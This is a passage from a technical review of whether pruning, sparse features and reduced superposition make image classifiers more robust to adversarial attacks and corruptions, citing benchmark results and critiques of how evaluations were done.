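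|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.9 | 78.12 | 42.78 | 79.28 | 46.92 |
| 90% | 80.5 | 49.5 | 78.31 | 43.81 | 76.74 | 43.34 |
| 95% | 78.9 | 48.7 | 76.58 | 42.61 | 76.16 | 42.45 |
| 99% | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.59 | 35.56 | 72.21 | 38.80 |

Sehwag and colleagues also ran AutoAttack themselves, which lowered accuracy to 48.3 per cent for the full VGG-16 and 44.8 per cent for the version with 95 per cent of its weights removed. The loss from pruning was about the same as under PGD, so HYDRA does not appear to mask gradients. Pruning hurt larger networks less. A WideResNet-28-10 lost only 0.3 points when 90 per cent of its weights were removed, compared with 1.4 for a narrower version.

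Selecting which weights to keep can make a network more robust even when the remaining weights are unchanged. Sehwag and colleagues started with an ordinarily trained VGG-16 that had 95.0 per cent clean accuracy and no robustness to PGD. They trained HYDRA's scores on adversarial examples and used them to remove half of the weights, without fine-tuning the rest. The remaining subnetwork had 43.5 per cent robust accuracy, below the 51.9 per cent that the full network reaches with ordinary adversarial training. The selection is itself a form of adversarial training here, because the scores were trained on attacks.

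HYDRA also raised some certified accuracies, which are proven lower bounds on accuracy under any attack within a smaller budget of 2/255. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 45.5 to 47.0 per cent with 90 per cent of the weights removed, and magnitude pruning did almost as well at 46.9 per cent. These figures may overstate the gain in robustness, because a sparser network can be easier to certify without being harder to attack, and the pruned networks again had extra training.

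### Pruned networks under a common test

Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for robust pruning, only nine of which had been evaluated with AutoAttack. They retested the 11 with working code. For five of these, they also report the robust accuracy of the full network before pruning, which allows ten before-and-after comparisons on CIFAR-10 across ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, robust accuracy was lower in nine of the ten. Eight of the losses were between 0.5 and 4.1 percentage points, and one was 14.6. Robust accuracy rose only for the VGG-16 pruned with HYDRA, by 1.0 point.

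How much a method removes from each layer mattered as much as how it chooses which weights to remove. HARP, a successor to HYDRA, learns a separate sparsity for every layer and was one of only two methods to keep more than 40 per cent robust accuracy with 99 per cent of the weights removed. On a ResNet-18, simple magnitude pruning gained 2.5 points from a rule that varies sparsity between layers and needs little computation. This brought it to 42.19 per cent, above several more complicated methods.

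*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent comparison that includes channel pruning. Its method makes the choice of mask more stable by training the importance scores to work even after a small harmful change. This usually adds about a point, but the method also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning. The full networks were trained without that perturbation, so the original versions of HARP and HYDRA make a cleaner comparison. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are below.

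| Network and method | Full network (%) | 90% of weights removed (%) | 99% of weights removed (%) | Channels removed, 4 times less computation (%) | Channels removed, 15 times less computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.36 | 49.47 | 42.24 | 49.60 | 48.28 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 49.36 | 46.76 | 36.10 | 49.32 | 38.69 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 45.09 | 45.53 | 41.38 | 47.37 | 37.38 |
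| VGG-16, HYDRA | 45.09 | 43.07 | 33.24 | 47.02 | 33.15 |

Removing 90 per cent of the weights with HARP changes the results by no more than the variation between runs. Moderate channel pruning leaves the ResNet-18 unchanged and improves the VGG-16 by about two points with either method. The VGG-16 result is the best evidence that removing channels can add robustness. But the full networks had 100 epochs of training, while the pruned ones had another 20 for choosing the mask and 100 for fine-tuning. Giving the full VGG-16 the same additional training would show whether the missing channels or the longer schedule raised the pruned network's accuracy.

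The training recipe can matter more than pruning. In the 2024 benchmark, the ResNet-18 pruned by 90 per cent with HARP scored 45.40 per cent, four points below the 2025 result, although the two unpruned networks were almost identical. Results for channel pruning with HYDRA vary even more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of a VGG-16's filters, which also cuts computation roughly fourfold, accuracy under PGD fell from 51.9 to 38.0 per cent. In the 2025 tests, accuracy after a similar reduction was 47.02 per cent under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD.

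On ImageNet, pruning reduced robust accuracy much more. A 50-layer ResNet fell from 36.82 per cent robust accuracy to 33.01 with HARP at 80 per cent sparsity and 24.05 at 90 per cent. HYDRA did worse at both levels. These networks had only 25 epochs of fine-tuning, so a longer schedule might recover some of the loss. On SVHN, the results were erratic. The full WideResNet-28-4 scored 42.35 per cent. When pruned with HYDRA, it scored 36.29 with 90 per cent of the weights removed but 43.99 with 95 per cent removed.

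The belief that pruning improves robustness persists, partly because of weaker tests. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which is mainly about reinforcement learning, cites work on "lottery tickets", subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights. In that work, tickets pruned by up to about 96 per cent beat the full network on adversarial accuracy. The benchmark of Piras and colleagues lists FGSM and PGD, but not AutoAttack, as the attacks used in the lottery ticket work. The designers of a framework that combines pruning with adversarial training concluded that compression can maintain robustness if the method takes robustness into account, and may reduce it otherwise. This conclusion, cited in the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), is closer to the results of the retests.

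Pruning might also limit robust overfitting by leaving the network less capacity to memorise its training images. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that suitable sparsity greatly narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, while test accuracy remains competitive. However, the gap can narrow because training accuracy falls, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that a network is more robust. The paper's Flying Bird method, which removes and restores weights during training, had the highest AutoAttack score (46.49 per cent) among the ResNet-18s with 90 per cent of weights removed in the 2024 benchmark. The benchmark gives no result for an unpruned network trained in the same way.

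### Corrupted images

HYDRA's objective covers only small changes to pixel values, as *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) points out, so its results are little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. The most favourable evidence on corruption is in *A Winning Hand* (2021), which used CIFAR-10-C to test ResNet-18s with 90 per cent of their weights removed. The best pruned network had 96.3 per cent accuracy on clean images and averaged 90.1 per cent on corrupted ones, compared with 95.5 and 89.2 per cent for the full network. Both were trained with AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each training image.

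AugMix augmentation improved robustness far more than pruning did. The full network averaged 73.7 per cent on corrupted images without AugMix. Augmentation added 15.5 points, and pruning added another 0.9. The best pruned network was made by removing weights in rounds and retraining after each round. Pruned networks made by selecting from random starting weights, with the same augmentation, reached only about 88 per cent, which is below the full network trained with AugMix.

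Excessive pruning harms accuracy on corrupted images too. Piras and colleagues tested their pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C at the middle severity level. A ResNet-18 pruned with HARP scored 72.5 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity, 72.3 at 95 per cent and 68.5 at 99 per cent. The accuracy of a VGG-16 pruned with HYDRA fell from 68.8 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity to 59.1 at 99 per cent.

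## Does learning fewer or sparser features reduce vulnerability?

Small classifiers are harder to attack when they rely on fewer inputs or store fewer features in the same space. The evidence from full-size networks is weaker and mostly indirect. Adversarial training seems to discard features that an attacker could easily reverse. Without adversarial training, making features sparse has given large image models little protection against attacks, though it has helped more against random noise.

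### Sparse projections

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a classical way to summarise data with fewer numbers. It finds the directions along which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along the first r of them. Each direction, or component, normally gives some weight to every pixel. Sparse PCA forces most of these weights to zero, so each component depends on only a few pixels. This sparsity is part of the representation and stays the same for every image, whereas the masks of CAS and CIFS change from image to image.

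Steunou compared the two methods as the first stage of a classifier. The features are $z = W^\top x$, where each column of W is a component, and a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $v^\top z + b$. The two stages together form a single linear model with pixel weights $Wv$. The ε‖w‖₁ bound derived earlier therefore applies, and no attack within the budget can change the prediction as long as

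$$|v^\top z + b| > \varepsilon\,\lVert Wv\rVert_1$$

With more than two classes, the predicted class's lead over each other class must pass the same test, with v replaced by the difference between the two classes' weights.

A case with four pixels, one component, v = 1 and b = 0 shows when sparsity helps. Pixel values are relative to the average image, and the two components compared each have length 1.

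| | Dense component | Sparse component |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel weights Wv | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| ‖Wv‖₁ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Score for the image (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 1.13 |
| Prediction safe for ε below | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score for the image (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Prediction safe for ε below | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the safe budget is the average value of the pixels the component uses. Sparsity raises this budget for the first image, where the component keeps the strong pixels, and lowers it for the second, where the component keeps the weak ones. Steunou acknowledges that, in general, sparsity enlarges the safe budget for a given score but does not guarantee a large score.

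The certificate also depends on $Wv$, which can be dense even if every component is sparse. On handwritten digits, sparse PCA kept about 5 per cent of the weights, or about 39 of the 784 pixels in each component. Two hundred such components have about 7,840 non-zero weights in total, an average of ten per pixel.

For attacks with a Euclidean budget, the certificate uses $\lVert Wv\rVert_2$, and the argument for sparsity is weaker. Steunou bounds this quantity using the operator norm of W (the most W can stretch a vector, relative to its length). The components of ordinary PCA are perpendicular and have length 1, so the operator norm is exactly 1. Sparse components of length 1 need not be perpendicular, and their operator norm is at least 1. Sparsity therefore cannot tighten this general bound, although it may still reduce $\lVert Wv\rVert_2$ for a particular classifier.

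The experiments fed 100 to 200 components into a small non-linear network with two hidden layers. Clean accuracy was almost the same with ordinary and sparse PCA. On the digits, under FGSM at ε = 0.1, accuracy fell below 80 per cent with ordinary PCA and stayed above 95 per cent with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70 per cent with sparse PCA. The advantage of sparse PCA was even clearer under 40-step PGD.

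Sparse PCA also did better on a second task, telling planes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, but its advantage was slight under the gradient-free Square Attack. Both projections are linear, so they don't mask gradients, but the small network that follows them might, and the experiments don't rule this out.

These results show that a sparse projection is a better starting point than a dense one, but the dense projection is a weak baseline. By comparison, the adversarially trained digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues classified about 82 per cent of FGSM examples correctly at the larger budget of ε = 0.25. The certificates cover only linear classifiers, and Steunou did not test deep networks or more than 200 components.

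### More features than dimensions

Sparse PCA limits how many pixels each feature uses, but a network's vulnerability may also depend on how many features each layer represents. Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as fur, that the network represents as a direction in activation space, which may involve many channels. A layer with 512 channels can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions are not quite perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

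The cost is interference. Let $u_i$ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength in the current input. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(u_i^\top u_j)$$

The sum is the contribution of all the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at once, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove what is left.

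An attacker can instead change many features slightly. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.05. Changing feature j directly moves the reading by 0.05, and changing the others adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total is 0.55, so interference makes the attack 11 times as effective. Under a Euclidean budget, the gain is only a factor of √2, because each additional feature changed uses up some of the budget.

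If this account is right, removing channels could make a network easier to attack. Halving the channels halves the number of dimensions, but the network may still store the same features, in which case their directions would overlap more. To reduce this interference, a method has to lower the number of features relative to the number of dimensions.

### Interference in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress n features into m dimensions with a matrix W and then reconstruct them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ for a stored feature contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative weights that an attacker can exploit. The models used more superposition when each feature was active less often, so Elhage and colleagues controlled it by changing how often features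 were active in the data.

Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks with a Euclidean norm of 10 per cent of the average input's. Gradient attacks worked poorly when the ReLUs were inactive 99 per cent of the time, a case of gradient masking, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

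*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. When one feature in such a pair is active, it makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Robustness therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

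In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied classification instead of reconstruction. Their inputs contain several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the true class after an attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. Their linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes.

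For such a network, the weights alone determine the Euclidean attack that best turns class j into class k. The perturbation is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights of the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, so it was exploiting the overlaps between classes. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 0.2.

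| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions (%) | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions (%) | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Moving along a row also adds classes, which makes the task harder. The added classes can't explain the whole decline, because ten classes in five dimensions were far more robust than eight in two dimensions (87.2 against 11.1 per cent). When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example all failed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

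Interference could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data forced different models into the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent when the data allowed different arrangements.

### The same idea in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 to train vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and varied its width. The ten classes must overlap in a layer with two dimensions but can all be perpendicular in one with ten. They attacked the networks using PGD at ε = 2/255.

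| Dimensions per class | Clean (%) | Corrupted images (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 1.0 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

As clean accuracy rises, accuracy on corrupted images rises too, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability. The result is also evidence against superposition in the last layer as the main cause, because widening that layer reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still contribute.

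The overlaps between class weights did predict how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on these other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Interference therefore describes how an attack changes the other class scores, but attacks on these networks succeed almost as often when there is little interference.

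A regulariser can increase interference even in a wide layer. When Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) in transformers without a narrow layer, the activations fell from about 29 effective dimensions to six. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They did not report whether attacks became more successful.

Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. They could not measure it directly because nobody knows the full list of features in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a long list of features and are trained to reconstruct each activation pattern from a few of them. For a fixed number of active features, the reconstructions were better for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and better still for those trained against larger attacks.

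They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, which would be the more important test.

Their autoencoders found more active features on attacked images. In the last group of residual blocks, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128, so an attack does not always activate many more features. The increase under PGD resembles the extra active channels that Bai and colleagues observed, and in both cases the extra activity could be a cause of the vulnerability or only a symptom of it.

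### Adversarial training as feature selection

The linear model explains why adversarial training might reduce the number of features. Suppose feature i supports the correct class with an average strength of $\mu_i$. An $L_\infty$ attacker can reduce that support by ε, so the feature's average contribution to the score under attack is

$$|w_i|\,(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$$

A feature weaker than the attack budget hurts the classifier under attack, however useful it is on clean images, so its best weight is zero. Ordinary training keeps the feature because it uses only clean images. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the budget is twice the strength of a weak feature, so every weak feature hurts under attack.

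*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, published in August 2026, used the toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions to test whether a network in superposition makes the same selection. Thirty randomly chosen features were "robust", with values of up to 6, and the other 70 were "non-robust", with values of up to 0.2. The study varied how often features were inactive, from 78 to 90 per cent of the time, and counted a feature as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01.

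Adversarial training dropped the 70 non-robust features and no others at all four levels of sparsity tested. When features were inactive 88 or 90 per cent of the time, ordinary training dropped none, so the network had room for the features that adversarial training removed.

A rough calculation shows that an attacker can create or erase a non-robust feature, but not a typical active robust one. At 90 per cent sparsity, about three robust features are active at a time, with values near 5.7, so a typical input has a Euclidean length of about 9.5. The attack budget is a tenth of the average length, or about 0.95, which is nearly five times the largest value of a non-robust feature but only a sixth of the value of a typical active robust one.

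Dropping these 70 features also did little harm to reconstruction, because together they supply only about 0.3 per cent of the total squared signal. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, dropping the weak features lowers clean accuracy. The toy experiment shows that adversarial training can identify features below the attacker's reach without anyone specifying which they are, but it does not show that adversarial training would drop features that matter as much to the task as those weak features do.

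Adversarial training also drops features that are not weak. In an earlier experiment in the same study, all 100 features had the same range of values, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Storing fewer features reduces interference among the rest, which may be worthwhile in itself. The study excluded the extremes of sparsity, where both kinds of training dropped most features or none.

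If adversarial training selects features in a similar way in real networks, that would help explain why modules such as CAS and CIFS add so little to it. Training would already have selected features by how useful they remain under attacks of the relevant strength. A module would have to find the fragile features that training missed, using less direct evidence such as activation size or relevance. The selection would also explain part of the drop in clean accuracy, since some of the discarded features were useful on clean images.

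### Removing one known brittle component

A more direct approach is to identify a fragile feature and remove it by design. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) does this for a quantum classifier, which encodes an image in the state of quantum bits. The classifier gives the same answer when the image rotates by a multiple of 45 degrees. It samples the image at eight points on each of many concentric rings and splits each ring into its average brightness and several patterns of variation around that average.

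Krumtünger and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied more on the average of each ring or on the patterns within it. Shuffling the points within each ring destroys the patterns but keeps the average, while subtracting the average keeps the patterns. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 84 to 35 per cent with shuffled rings and to 55 per cent without averages, so the patterns mattered more. On planes and frogs, accuracy fell less, from 76 to 69 per cent with shuffled rings and to 72 per cent without averages.

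They then trained classifiers on the altered images and attacked them with adversarial examples computed on ordinary networks. Compared with classifiers trained on normal images, those trained without ring averages were more robust and those trained on shuffled rings were less robust, which showed that the averages were the brittle component. But training without the averages lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 18 points, depending on the dataset.

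A less drastic alternative was to train on normal images and project out the ring averages during evaluation. This improved robustness against attacks from all four ordinary networks and preserved clean accuracy better than adversarial training did. Adversarial training protected better against attacks from the linear classifier and the small fully connected network, while the projection protected better against attacks from the two convolutional networks.

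The comparison favours the projection somewhat, because the adversarial training was weak. It used one-step FGSM examples computed on the linear classifier rather than the quantum classifier. All the test attacks were also transferred. The linear classifier relies mainly on ring averages, so attacks computed on it target the component that the projection removes. An attacker who knew about the projection would use the whole perturbation budget on the remaining patterns. Krumtünger and colleagues leave white-box attacks to future work.

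CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, offers a parallel. A typographic attack misleads it by placing a written word in the picture. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) intervened on 495 of 49,152 autoencoder features, about 1 per cent, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The intervention beat the best existing defence, which changes the text side of CLIP, on one of three benchmarks and was competitive on the other two. Combining both methods gave the best results on all three. Typographic attacks are narrow and easy to recognise, whereas an attacker who changes pixels can choose among many features.

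### Noise and attacks in large models

Claims that sparse features improve robustness often concern noise. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied features that each respond to a single kind of thing, obtained with a sparse autoencoder or a training method that keeps all features non-negative. They trained linear classifiers on these and on ordinary features, using 100 ImageNet classes. With correct training labels, accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent for all three types of feature. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4 per cent with ordinary features, 45.9 with the autoencoder and 48.1 with the non-negative features. Sparse features also helped on images with random noise, more so as the noise increased. The tests did not include adversarial attacks.

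Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, addressed changes of domain. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but often lowers it on other kinds of image. It also replaces most of the model's features. Only 19 per cent of the original autoencoder features remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method penalises any feature that becomes active on an image where it was inactive before fine-tuning, so the model has to adjust the strength of features it already uses.

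This matched or exceeded the best earlier results on ImageNet and its variants. But Morelli and colleagues note that an ordinary squared penalty on changes to the activations already recovers most of the robustness. Sparse features mainly add control over which changes the penalty allows. These tests did not involve an attacker either.

Stevinson and colleagues directly compared noise and attacks. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into one layer of CLIP at a time, so that later layers received only its reconstruction. They used images that the unmodified model classified correctly and attacked versions (ε = 0.02, about 5/255) that it always misclassified.

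| Accuracy with the autoencoder in | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Layer 5 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| Layer 8 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| Layer 11 | 86 | 85 | 11 |

The sparse reconstruction preserved the model's existing resistance to noise but removed almost none of the attack, even though the adversarial examples were made using the model without an autoencoder and so were not adapted to it. The best result, 11 per cent in layer 11, came with a loss of 14 points on clean images. Stevinson and colleagues were checking that the autoencoder passes the attack on, not testing a defence, and they did not train the autoencoder to resist attacks.

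The results for language models are more favourable. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, adding an autoencoder to six models reduced the median success rate of one kind of attack from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent and of another from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent. It is unclear how far these attacks were adapted to the defence, because the paper attributes the same figures to attacks optimised through the autoencoder in one place and to attacks transferred from the original model in another.
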